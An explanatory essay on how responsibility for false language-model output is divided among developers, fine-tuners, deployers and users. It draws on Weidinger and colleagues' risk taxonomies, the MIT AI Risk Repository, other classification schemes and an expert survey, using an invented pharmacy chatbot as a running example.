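# Who is responsible for false output from language models: developers, fine-tuners, deployers or users

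## The stages of a language model's life and the parties at each

A language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do many of the assistants on the websites of shops, banks and airlines. Their output is sometimes false, and the false parts read as fluently as the true ones. When a false answer harms someone's health or finances, it is often unclear who is responsible, because several organisations may have worked on the model before the user typed a question.

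Four parties matter most. The developer trains a general-purpose model from scratch. A fine-tuner trains somebody else's model further. A deployer puts a model into a product and offers it to the public, and the end user asks questions and reads the answers. People in the field call the developer's end of this sequence upstream and the user's end downstream. One company can hold several of these roles. Some lists are longer, such as the one in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), which separately includes suppliers of data and of computing infrastructure, and intermediaries.

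### From raw text to an answer

Most developers publish little about how they train their models. Olmo 3 is a convenient model to follow because the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released it in late 2025 with its training data, code and intermediate versions. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of training.

The institute first gathered and cleaned about nine trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) of web pages, scientific papers and other material, then drew a training mix of about six trillion from them. It removed duplicates but let documents it rated highly appear more than once. Choices like these determine how often a statement appears in a model's training data.

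Pre-training came next. The model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more probable. The larger version of Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights and was trained this way on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Two shorter rounds followed, one on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-answering, and one on another 100 billion tokens to improve the model's handling of long documents. The three rounds took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 specialised chips. The result was a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not yet work well as an assistant.

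Post-training took about nine days. The institute trained the base model on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers. It finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a grading procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The institute made two variants from the same base model, one that writes out long reasoning before it answers and another that replies briefly and directly. Pre-training and post-training overlap somewhat, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of pre-training to prepare the model for post-training. This overlap makes it harder to attribute a falsehood to one stage or the other.

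Up to this point the developer decides everything and can inspect everything, including the text, the intermediate versions and the test scores. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes of the industry in general that developers know the limitations of their models but not what people will do with them.

Outsiders see far less of the training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, puts the training text at more than ten trillion tokens. It names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. For the websites that OpenAI crawled itself, it gives only types, such as research repositories, government resources and community sites. A company that builds on the model and catches it repeating a myth therefore cannot look up how often the myth appeared in the training text. Other developers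 also disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on what they disclose, and the average was about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of that fall may come from the index's new criteria and new companies in 2025, but most of the companies in both editions lost points. The weakest areas included training data and what happens to models after release.

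Once a model is finished, its developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let others send requests (a closed model), or publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model). Other companies can fine-tune either kind. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of two firms that fine-tune OpenAI's closed models on their own legal data. In such arrangements the developer supplies the model and the computers, while the client supplies the documents and the expertise, so both shape the result. With an open-weight model the fine-tuner works alone, and the developer may never know. The fine-tuner knows its own data and can measure how the model's behaviour changed, but it has to take the original training data on trust unless the developer has published it, as the Allen Institute did.

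The deployer adds to the model without changing its weights. It writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. It may add retrieval, in which a search program fetches documents while the model is answering so that the answer can be based on them. It also designs the interface, which may include links to the answer's sources or a button for reaching a human. OpenAI calls deployers "developers", and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls them "operators".

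Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, gives the example of an airline whose system prompt tells the model not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers do not take its remarks for an official forecast of delays. Claude should comply and tell a customer who asks that it cannot discuss the subject. Anthropic also has Claude assume, unless the context indicates otherwise, that the deployer is not following the conversation live and that the user may be unable to see the system prompt. Where several firms stand between developer and user, each can add a prompt, but according to *Position is Power* (2025) each sees only the one it wrote. That paper is about bias, but a firm trying to find out which prompt led to a false statement would also be unable to see the other firms' prompts.

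The end user chooses what to ask, what background to give and how far to trust the reply. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's account of its rules for model behaviour, describes truthfulness as a default that users can override with an explicit instruction, such as a request for a different factual stance. The other parties cannot see most of what happens to an answer afterwards. OpenAI acknowledges that the model has only the conversation to go on, which rarely reveals the user's full situation or what the user will do with the answer.

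### One firm, or several

OpenAI is behind nearly everything a ChatGPT user sees. It gathered the data, trained the model, wrote the system prompt and built the interface. Unless users opt out, it may also use their conversations to train later models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, mentions changes to the composition of the pre-training data and to the grading in reinforcement learning. It also describes tests modelled on difficult conversations from real use. Those tests covered harmful requests, not factual accuracy, but OpenAI could use the same access to conversations to test accuracy. A firm in this position can at least try to trace a false answer back to the training data, and can choose the stage at which to correct it.

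Customer service often works differently. The software company Intercom makes Fin, an automated agent that other businesses use to answer their own customers. Fin used to run on OpenAI's GPT models and later on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. In March 2026, Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* announced that practically all English-language chats and emails now ran on Intercom's own model, Apex. Intercom made Apex by further training an open-weight model that it had not pre-trained itself, and it declined to tell reporters which one. A spokesperson quoted in VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6* cited competitive reasons and a plan to switch base models over time.

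Suppose a pharmacy puts such an agent on its website. The pharmacy supplies the help articles and policies. Intercom supplies the rest, which Fin describes as a set of specialised models. One searches the articles, another ranks the results and pushes outdated pages down, Apex writes the answer, and another decides when to call in a human. *AI model training and fine-tuning* (Doyle, 2025) tells Intercom's clients that they cannot choose the model. Intercom is therefore the fine-tuner and also does much of a deployer's work. The pharmacy, whose name is on the page, is a deployer that controls little more than its own texts.

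Intercom can probably see more of this chain than any other party, since it trains on records of past Fin conversations, including the articles that the search program fetched. It also decides what counts as success. According to VentureBeat, the company trained Apex on whether conversations ended in a resolution, and it charges clients $0.99 for each one resolved. One hopes that resolved conversations are usually correct, but a false answer can also end in a resolution. Even Intercom may know little about the unnamed base model. If that model came from DeepSeek, Meta or Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, its maker belongs to a group that averaged 30 points in the index of Wan and colleagues.

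The term for this short sight is the "accountability horizon": companies see their direct contractual partners and not much beyond, as *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains it. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, make the idea more exact. They draw the chain as a graph in which every model or dataset is a point and an arrow runs from each component to whatever somebody builds from it. If a firm can see *m* steps back along the arrows, any interaction between components further away is hidden from it. Two more difficulties follow from how training works:

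- Contributions blend, like ingredients in a soup. Different combinations of upstream data and training can produce a final model that behaves in exactly the same way, so its behaviour alone does not reveal who contributed what.
- Some upstream changes are irreversible downstream. A supplier may alter a model in such a way that nothing the next firm does to it will bring the old behaviour back.

The arrows can also form a loop, as when a company publishes articles that a model wrote and a developer later collects them as training text. A falsehood that began downstream could then reappear upstream, in the next model's training text. It remains unknown how often any of this makes the source of a false statement harder to find, because these are only definitions and illustrations, and the experiments that Hopkins and colleagues ran concern explanations and fairness.

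### Kinds of false output

The pharmacy's chatbot can mislead customers in several ways, which differ in who could have prevented them. The examples are invented.

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | False or misleading content that nobody produced in order to mislead | The chatbot tells a customer that a tablet is fine with alcohol. The leaflet warns against it. |
| Disinformation | False content that somebody produces in order to mislead | A competitor has a model write fifty reviews by non-existent customers who fell ill after using the pharmacy's cough syrup. |
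| Hallucination | A plausible falsehood that the model makes up | The chatbot recommends the syrup on the strength of "a 2019 trial by Dr Lindqvist". There was no trial and there is no Dr Lindqvist. |
| Imitated falsehood | A falsehood that the model repeats because it was common in the training text | "If you go out with wet hair, you will catch a cold." |
| True but misleading answer | A correct statement that leaves the reader with a false belief | A customer with a stomach ulcer asks whether ibuprofen is safe. "Most people take it without any problems." |
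| Once-true answer | A statement that was correct at an earlier date | "The branch closes at ten." Since the spring it has closed at eight. |

Misinformation is a broad category that normally includes hallucinations, imitated falsehoods, misleading truths and outdated answers. Disinformation differs in that it is meant to deceive. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) treats misinformation as a separate risk area and puts disinformation under malicious uses. A deployer can also introduce the intent to deceive. If the pharmacy had used its system prompt to stop the chatbot from ever mentioning side effects, so as to sell more ibuprofen, the reassuring answer in the table would be the same, word for word, but it would be hard to call it an innocent mistake.

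The customer also cannot tell these kinds of error apart by reading the answer. The wrong closing time might come from an old help article, an old web page in the training data, or no source at all. To find out, someone has to check the system prompt, the fetched documents and the training data, and when several firms are involved, perhaps none of them has all three.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

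Anthropic describes itself as "ultimately responsible for Claude" and says in the next paragraph that deployers take on responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms. These statements are compatible only because "responsible" has more than one meaning. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain, retold in *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain is responsible for the safety of the passengers and crew because that is the job, and for the loss of the ship because the drinking caused it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's distinctions to AI. A discussion of false output needs to distinguish four meanings.

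Having caused the falsehood is the widest of these senses of responsibility. Porter and colleagues count as a cause any necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome, even if it is not the only cause or the most important one. In the closing-time example, the pharmacy left an old article online, the search program fetched it, the model repeated it, and the customer asked the question. Each of these is a cause on this test, so causation alone will rarely single out one party.

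Being able to prevent a falsehood is different from causing it. The pharmacy cannot retrain the model, but it can correct the article in a minute. Intercom could add a check that catches errors it did not cause. Ability is also harder to establish than a yes-or-no fact, because it varies in degree and prevention takes resources.

Whether a party has a duty to prevent false output depends on its role, and the duty can be moral, legal or part of the job. Porter and colleagues hold that a duty should be clear, suited to its context, free of conflict with the party's other duties, and achievable by whoever bears it. Their example of an unachievable duty is having to take over from a self-driving car in an instant. Being able to prevent a falsehood is therefore necessary for having a duty to prevent it, but not sufficient, since many people who could prevent it have no obligation to.

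*What's my role?* (2024) takes legal liability to include compensation, court orders and punishment. A party may have to pay for harm that it neither caused nor could have stopped, as an insurer does. Moral blame is a separate question, and it usually depends on what a party knew and controlled. Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can be a cause, but not that it can owe duties or be liable, so duties and liability have to fall on people and institutions.

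A customer who acted on a chatbot's false answer can ask who caused the falsehood, who could have prevented it, who had a duty to prevent it, and who must pay. The answer to all four questions may be the same party, whether the developer, the fine-tuner, the deployer or the customer, or it may be different for each. If the falsehood can be traced to a particular stage, that helps show who caused it, but it may or may not settle who had a duty to prevent it or who must pay.

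## How Weidinger and colleagues place the origin of misinformation

Weidinger and colleagues wrote their 2021 report at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. They worked on it from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. DeepMind released it alongside a study of Gopher, its new language model. DeepMind's announcement, *Language modelling at scale*, lists confidently spreading incorrect information among the faults that persisted regardless of model size. The report is therefore a developer's account of the kind of model that developer builds, written when few outsiders could examine such models.

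Weidinger and colleagues cover the risks of operating a language model and leave out those that depend on a specific application, although they discuss chatbots in general. The old help article that gave the pharmacy's customer the wrong closing time is therefore outside their scope. This limit matters to anyone who uses their list to assign responsibility, because the causes it includes will tend to be in the model.

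The list has 21 risks in six areas, and each area has a stated mechanism.

| Area | Risks | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | The model accurately reflects natural speech, including the unjust and toxic parts of its training text. |
| Information hazards | 3 | The model predicts private or dangerous information that its training text contains or implies. |
| Misinformation harms | 3 | The model assigns high probability to false, misleading, nonsensical or poor information. |
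| Malicious uses | 4 | People use the model to cause harm on purpose. |
| Human-computer interaction harms | 3 | Applications such as chatbots engage the user in conversation. |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | 4 | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others. |

### Why a model rates falsehoods as probable

The three misinformation risks share one mechanism and differ in what happens to the reader:

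- The user comes to believe something false. In the invented example, the model tells a user that people in the UK drive on the right.
- The answer causes material harm, for instance in medicine or law. A user describes a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision, and the model suggests a hangover, although these can be signs of an aneurysm. The answer need not be strictly false, since leaving out something critical can do the same damage.
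- The answer leads the user to do something unethical or illegal. The model cites a made-up study in which "physical escalation" helped 65% of quarrelling couples.

Weidinger and colleagues classify all three risks as observed rather than anticipated, but their evidence is uneven. Tests had shown that the language model GPT-3 rated false claims as likely. For material harm, they cite a medical chatbot built on GPT-3 that endorsed suicide in a trial with a fictitious patient. For unethical acts, they cite tests in which GPT-3 matched virtues to actions barely better than chance. This result shows a weakness in the model but does not establish that any user acted on bad advice.

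Weidinger and colleagues expect falsehoods partly because of the training text. Web pages contain mistakes and deliberate lies, and a model that learns to reproduce its text faithfully will give them some probability. Other text was never meant as fact, such as the sentence "Dragons live behind this mountain range" in a novel, and a model that draws on it to answer a factual question can give a false answer. How often names appear in the text also distorts answers. GPT-3 often named a common entity such as "America" when the right answer was a rare one, such as a town in Namibia.

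Cleaning the training text would not be enough to prevent hallucination. Suppose a model trains only on true sentences, including "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". It may then assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat", because the sentence fits the same pattern, even if Leila has no cat.

These cases stem from the difference between a likely sentence and a true one. "Pigs fly" may occur often in text but is false. "Birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" look almost identical, and two older models, ELMo and BERT, did not reliably tell such statements apart. The argument is informal, though later researchers have stated it mathematically. Truth can also depend on context. "Obama is president" is true or false depending on when it is said, and the training text does not capture that. Weidinger and colleagues think this may set a theoretical limit on what a model can learn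 from text alone, and they expect that larger models will not fully solve the problem.

Tests of GPT-3 and BERT are weak evidence of the error rates of models in 2026, but the example of Leila's cat does not depend on those tests. A bigger difficulty in assigning responsibility is that the report's reasons for false output do not all point to the same party. Only the developer can choose the original training text and method, but a deployer can supply missing context by putting today's date or the current opening hours into the system prompt. Missing context looks like a limit of the model mainly because Weidinger and colleagues consider the model on its own.

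### Right 99 times out of 100

The harm a falsehood does also depends on whether anyone believes it. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a model that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right half the time, because people would rely heavily on the better model and its failures would have more serious consequences. They call this arguable and cite no experiment for it.

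Suppose a better model makes 10 errors in a thousand answers and a worse one makes 500. If every error that somebody acts on does equal harm, the better model does more harm only if its users are over 50 times as likely to act on an error. Even if they act on every error, users of the worse model would have to act on fewer than 2% of its errors. This is possible, since few people would take medical advice from a model that is wrong half the time, but it is a strict condition. The argument that a better model can do more harm becomes more plausible if the questions change too, because people will probably bring a trusted model more questions, and more serious ones. The argument also counts only harm and leaves out the value of the better model's 990 correct answers.

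If the argument is even partly right, a developer cannot assume that making its model more accurate makes it safer. Safety depends on how much users trust the model's answers, which deployers influence by how they present the product. Accuracy scores do not measure this trust, and DeepMind conceded in its announcement that the available benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) were inadequate for cases where people believe a model's misinformation.

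### One falsehood, three areas

The taxonomy puts misplaced trust under human-computer interaction harms and deliberate deception under malicious uses. Counting misinformation harms, three of its six areas deal with falsehood.

Weidinger and colleagues' examples show how little separates their risk areas. Under malicious uses, a user requests an article accusing the vice president of a serious crime, and the model writes it. Under human-computer interaction, an anxious user asks for help, and the chatbot introduces itself as a fully qualified therapist. That claim is as false as the one about British roads, and the model may well produce it for the same reasons. Weidinger and colleagues put it in a different area because they are concerned there that people trust a chatbot too much when it seems human.

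The risk area in which Weidinger and colleagues place a harm suggests who is responsible for it. They trace misinformation to the model itself, which points to the developer. They trace malicious use to people with bad intentions, including both users and product makers. They trace interaction harms to the application, which points to whoever designed it.

If a pharmacy's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a tablet is safe to take with alcohol, classifying the answer as misinformation places the fault in the model. If the chatbot had introduced itself as "your pharmacist", the same answer would also count as an interaction harm, and someone would have to explain who gave it that title. Both classifications can be correct, so the one an analyst chooses depends partly on what they examined first and is poor evidence of who is at fault.

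Weidinger and colleagues also warn that people who see a chatbot as human-like may blame the chatbot itself, which cannot bear responsibility. This "accountability shift", as they call it, distracts from the responsibilities of the chatbot's developers.

### Origin as a partial guide to the remedy

In their discussion chapter Weidinger and colleagues ask at which juncture each risk arises, and they call this its point of origin. They name six:

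- the selection of training text
- the model's robustness, chiefly against leaking private information
- its formal structure and training process
- the computing cost of training and running it
- its intentional use
- the accessibility of applications built on it

Weidinger and colleagues place misinformation under formal structure and training process because, they argue, it is simpler to build a model that mirrors the associations in language than one that represents whether statements are true. They do not mention misinformation under the selection of training text, even though false text was one of their reasons for expecting it. The placement is defensible given the example of Leila's cat, but it gives too little weight to falsehoods that models imitate from their training text, which a developer can reduce by choosing the text more carefully.

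The origin of a problem is only a partial guide to what anyone should do about it. Weidinger and colleagues note that a solution further downstream can be more tractable than one at the source. They give the example of leaks of private data. The developer can remove the data from the training text, where the problem originates, and can also train the model with a method that limits how much it reveals about any individual. A product team can restrict who uses the model and for what. All of these measures can be used together.

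Knowing the origin still helps to rule out remedies that cannot work. A leaked secret and a correctly inferred one look much the same to the person affected, but deleting the secret from the training text would stop only the leak, because the model could still infer the secret from other clues. Similarly, removing a myth from the training text would not stop a model from inventing a clinical trial.

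Many actors can help remedy misinformation. Governments can write regulations and guidelines. Researchers can build more robust models and better tests, and affected communities can help create better datasets. A developer can limit the release of a model or redirect its research, and a product designer can change the interface. Weidinger and colleagues mostly list kinds of measures without assigning them to actors. They treat allocating responsibility clearly as a separate task from finding the origin of misinformation and choosing the remedy.

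Weidinger and colleagues doubt that measures applied to a single model are enough to address misinformation. A product designer can prevent a voice assistant from presenting itself as a submissive woman, but they argue that misinformation is bound up with the society in which people use the model. Reducing it therefore also takes concerted work by policymakers, civil society and others to make public debate more resilient. This argument is convincing for the loss of shared trust in information, one of the harms they have in mind. It is much less convincing for the answer about the tablet and alcohol, which the pharmacy and its supplier can correct on their own.

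### Four grounds for the developer's responsibility

Having spread the remedies so widely, Weidinger and colleagues nevertheless conclude that much of the responsibility falls on those who develop language models. They do not derive this from the point of origin. They give four grounds, all of them facts about the industry in 2021:

- Research turned into products quickly, which made it harder for third parties to anticipate and reduce the risks.
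- Training a model, or adapting it to a task, took great skill and computing power.
- Only a few research groups and application developers had access to raw models.
- The organisation that trained a model often built the application too.

Each ground concerns who was in a position to act, so each can weaken as the industry changes.

Models still reach the public quickly. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025), a later paper with Weidinger again as first author, found that these systems had only recently moved from research into real use and that the methods for testing them were not yet mature. After four years of ChatGPT, no deployer can claim to be surprised that a language model makes things up. But it is still hard for a deployer to foresee where a particular new model will fail, and Intercom, which plans to switch base models over time, would face this difficulty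 again with every switch. The speed of release is still a good reason to look to the developer for a model's particular weaknesses, but it no longer excuses a deployer that took no precautions against false answers in general.

Most companies still lack the skill and money to train a model from scratch. Even Olmo 3, with roughly a ninth of Gopher's 280 billion weights, needed weeks of computing. Adapting a model is now routine for firms such as Intercom, and the pharmacy can correct a help page without training a model. Skill and cost are therefore still a reason to hold the developer responsible for the base model, but a much weaker reason to hold it responsible for what others add.

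**Access** is the ground that has weakened most, because anyone can now test an open-weight model for falsehoods and train it further. But few developers also publish their training data, so an outsider who discovers that a model repeats a falsehood often cannot find out why.

Whether one firm both develops and deploys the model varies by product. The 2021 argument applies in full to OpenAI and ChatGPT, but it fails for the pharmacy's chatbot, because the maker of the base model may never have heard of the pharmacy. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) similarly notes that in everyday uses, such as drafting messages and giving recommendations, it may become unclear how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and end users.

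Together, the four grounds still make a strong case against a developer that runs its own assistant on a closed model. The case against the developer of an open-weight model is weaker, at least where a capable firm has retrained the model and sells the result.

### The 2022 version and the move to evaluation

Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) added a fifth ground in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, a shorter conference version, which is that some risks may be easier to address during early research and training than during product development. This ground does not depend on how many firms share the market. Open weights strengthen it, because a developer cannot correct copies that other people have already downloaded. Their example, however, is harm that comes from the training data, such as discriminatory language, and they do not say whether the same applies to misinformation.

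The conference version omits the discussion of points of origin, including the warning that origin is only a partial guide. It also omits the 99% comparison and the example of Leila's cat. It replaces the comparison with a milder remark that better output on some tasks may lead users to believe misinformation on others. This concern is about a model whose quality is uneven and, unlike the original concern, does not require the better model to do more harm overall.

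The description of misinformation also changed, from the model assigning high probability to false information in the 2021 table to the model providing such information in the 2022 table. The new wording describes the output without specifying what produced it, although Weidinger and colleagues still attribute misinformation partly to the basic structure of language models. They merged unethical acts into material harm, which left two misinformation risks. They still count 21 risks in total, but their headings add up to 20.

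The 2022 version lists remedies for each observed risk. For misinformation, these include retrieval, citing sources within the answer, filtering out incorrect statements, and withholding answers on sensitive subjects. A developer can build any of them into a model, and a deployer can add several to a product. Weidinger and colleagues also report that larger models were, on balance, doing better at factual questions, whereas the 2021 report had stressed tests in which larger models did worse. They still doubted that size alone would be enough. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, later used this taxonomy as its starting point.

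Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues moved further from the search for a single origin in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They borrowed from safety engineering the idea that checking each component of a complex system separately is not enough, because harm can arise from how components and people interact. A false sentence is only a potential harm until a reader believes it, and some false output, such as a synthetic video of a cat scuba diving, will probably fool nobody.

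Weidinger and colleagues divide evaluation into three layers and ask who is best placed to carry out each. Their "application developers" are mostly deployers, though some also fine-tune.

| Layer | What to find out about misinformation | Who is best placed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How likely the model is to produce false output | The developer |
| Human interaction | Whether the output deceives users or changes their beliefs and behaviour | The application developer |
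| Systemic impact | Whether trust in public information falls and false synthetic content spreads | Governments, civil society groups and other third parties |

The developer has primary responsibility at the capability layer because it knows most about what it is building and has most control over it, but Weidinger and colleagues hold that all actors usually bear some responsibility at every layer. An application developer that fine-tunes a model or changes its filters is well placed to test those parts, and its records of real use can help with the systemic layer. Independent auditors also have good reason to test capabilities. Weidinger and colleagues note that one organisation often develops both the model and the application.

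In practice, evaluation was far from this division of labour. Weidinger and colleagues collected every relevant evaluation known to them up to 10 October 2023 and found that most tested capabilities, while few studied human interaction or systemic impact. Product companies often have the staff and equipment for user testing, but they have used them mainly to improve products and seldom publish what they learn about risks. The missing evidence was largely about whether people believed a model's falsehoods and what they did as a result, which the 99% argument also depends on.

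The 2023 scheme covers testing, but not who must correct a falsehood found in the tests or who must pay for the harm. Even for testing, the firm whose name is on the page is not always the one "best placed" to do it. In the pharmacy's case, the maker of the base model would test how often the model's output about medicines is false. Intercom would test Apex again after its own training. It would also do most of the deployer's share of the testing, including studying whether customers act on the answers, because a pharmacy is unlikely to have the staff for such a study.

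## How other taxonomies and an expert survey assign it

Other researchers have classified false output by asking different questions about it, and their answers point to different parties. Suppose a parent asks a pharmacy's chatbot how much of a children's syrup to give, and the chatbot replies 10 ml when the right dose is 5 ml. The model may have made up the number, or the search program may have fetched an old help article about a weaker version of the syrup and the model repeated its dose faithfully.

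### When a risk occurs

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the March 2026 version, which holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The researchers sort the risks both by kind of harm and by cause.

The kinds of harm fall into seven domains with 24 subdomains, adapted from the 2022 taxonomy of Weidinger and colleagues. The wrong dose fits best under "false or misleading information", which covers AI systems that inadvertently produce or spread falsehoods. It would also fit under "overreliance and unsafe use", whose definition mentions medical emergencies, or "lack of capability or robustness". The coders put each risk only in the most relevant subdomain, so the number of misinformation risks in the database depends partly on close judgments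 like this one.

For causes they ask three questions.

| Question | Answers, with share of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Whose decision or action causes the risk? | An AI system 42%, humans 38%, an interaction of the two or unclear 21% |
| Is the outcome an expected one? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, unclear about 30% |
| When does the risk occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, both or unclear 25% |

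The last row does not show that most false answers are the deployer's problem. The figures cover every kind of risk in the database, including weapons and unemployment, and they count entries in documents, not incidents, so a risk that ten documents list counts ten times. More importantly, the timing code records when a risk is said to occur. A model that learned a wrong dose in pre-training can mislead a parent only after its release, so the risk counts as post-deployment even though its cause is much older.

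The entry for Weidinger and colleagues' risk of false information is an example. PromptRiskDB's copy of it, *Disseminating false or misleading information*, lists the codes as AI, unintentional and post-deployment. Weidinger and colleagues had traced misinformation to the model's formal structure and training process, both of which come before deployment. The two are compatible if the timing code refers to when the reader is misled, since Weidinger and colleagues were explaining why. But Slattery and colleagues describe their causal taxonomy as a classification of origins, and a reader who takes the timing code in that sense will look for the cause after deployment instead of before it.

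The code "AI" has a different drawback because it does not identify anyone who could owe a duty. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks attributed to humans through training requirements and risks attributed to AI systems through technical standards. Somebody still has to meet those standards, and the code does not indicate whether that should be the developer, the fine-tuner or the deployer. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many "AI risks" require people to act during design, development or governance.

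Fine-tuners are also hard to place on a two-stage timeline. Intercom trained Apex from a base model that another company had already released, so an error introduced during that training would come after the base model's deployment but before Apex's. Slattery and colleagues accept that their timing categories are a simplification, since companies now retrain and update models continuously. Only one reviewer coded each risk, consulting the team where necessary, and the researchers have not yet formally tested whether independent coders would choose the same codes.

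### Where a risk originates

A scheme from India uses similar words for a different question. Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, classify risks in public digital services, so far mainly in education and lending. Their timing code records the stage at which a risk originates, and it has three values:

- **Development:** the risk enters during training or through gaps in the data.
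- **Deployment:** it emerges when an organisation puts the system to work, for instance because the output does not suit local conditions.
- **Usage:** it arises from how people interact with the system, such as by relying on it too much.

The code would probably be development if the model made up the dose, and deployment if the error came from the old article. The MIT timing code would be post-deployment in both cases.

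Aggarwal and colleagues lean heavily towards design as the underlying cause. They define AI safety risks as hazards that emerge from design flaws, and they argue that by the time harm appears in a working product, its causes were probably already in the design. Their test for such risks is whether a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce the harm. Almost any false answer would pass, because the reduction only has to be conceivable. The old article passes because a better search program might have ranked the page lower, yet the pharmacy could have solved the problem by deleting the page. Passing the test therefore points to one possible remedy, but does not establish that a design flaw caused the error or that the designer was the right party to fix it.

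Aggarwal and colleagues classify the cause of a failure separately from who is responsible for it. When a user makes a malicious deepfake (a synthetic image or recording of a real person), they identify the root cause as a design fault, the absence of safety guardrails. But they code the end user as the responsible entity, because the user acted on purpose. When a failure is intrinsic to the design, they code the AI system as responsible rather than its human designer.

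Aggarwal and colleagues list false output under several headings, some of which describe a cause. One is factual fabrication, as when bank chatbots mix public web text with internal documents and invent loan terms, so that customers pay unexpected penalties. Another is outdated data, as when school software keeps showing chapters from an old syllabus. They do not assign a stage or a responsible entity to these general headings, because the answer varies by domain and they consider it infeasible to do so in one step. This seems right, since even within one pharmacy the same wrong number can originate at two different stages.

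### Which component fails, and what to do about it

Engineers often prefer to ask which part of the system went wrong. Cui and colleagues, in a 2024 survey of risks in language model systems, divide a system into four modules: the input, the language model, the toolchain (the software and outside tools around the model) and the output. They discuss hallucination under the language model and untruthful content under the output, so one false answer can appear under both, as a tendency of the model and as the text that reaches the user. IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a public catalogue, separates the risks of training data, inference (running the model) and output, and lists hallucination under output. Knowing which component failed helps engineers repair a system, but it shows who is responsible only if it is clear who supplies and controls that component.

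The US standards agency NIST starts from what organisations should do. Its Generative AI Profile, voluntary guidance published in July 2024, covers twelve risks. NIST calls confidently stated false content "confabulation", and treats the wider spread of unreliable content, including deliberate campaigns, as a risk to "information integrity". It suggests actions, such as checking the sources and citations in a model's output before release and during use, and indicates the kinds of work involved, such as development, deployment and testing. Its suggestions for a single error, such as a wrong dose, can therefore apply to several parties. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation from the NIST risk framework that the profile builds on.

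None of these schemes includes the pharmacy's syrup, so the classifications below are interpretations.

| Scheme | The model made up the dose | The search program fetched an old article |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Formal structure and training process, which points to the developer | Outside the scope |
| Slattery and colleagues | AI, unintentional, post-deployment, which points to no particular party | Human, unintentional, post-deployment, which points to the pharmacy |
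| Aggarwal and colleagues | Development, which points to the developer or fine-tuner | Deployment, which points to the pharmacy or Intercom |
| Cui and colleagues | Language model, which points to the developer or fine-tuner | Toolchain, which points to Intercom |

The facts about the old article stay the same, but the party implied to be responsible changes from the pharmacy, which left the page online, to Intercom, which runs the search program.

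### What 272 experts thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about responsibility directly, rather than inferring it from a classification. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

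The experts rated the 24 risks in the MIT repository, each covering only the areas in which they had declared expertise. Seventy-one declared expertise in false or misleading information. For each risk, they scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). In the pharmacy's case, the maker of the base model would be the general-purpose developer, Intercom a specialised developer, and the pharmacy a deployer. A cloud company would be an infrastructure provider and a medicines regulator a governance actor. The parent would be a user, and the child who swallows the syrup an affected stakeholder.

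General-purpose developers received median scores of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks, and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) did on most of them. Affected stakeholders mostly received 2 to 3. Because developers scored high on nearly every risk, they probably did on false information too. The responsibility of users is less clear, because Saeri and colleagues report in their results that users bear at most moderate responsibility, but say in their discussion that deployers, infrastructure providers and users bear moderate to high responsibility across many risks.

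Experts agreed most about who bears primary responsibility and less about the middle of the scale. Saeri and colleagues counted a score as a consensus if at least 90% of the ratings were within one point of the median and most were exactly on it. A consensus can therefore include some disagreement. For a median of 4, ratings within one point range from moderate to primary responsibility.

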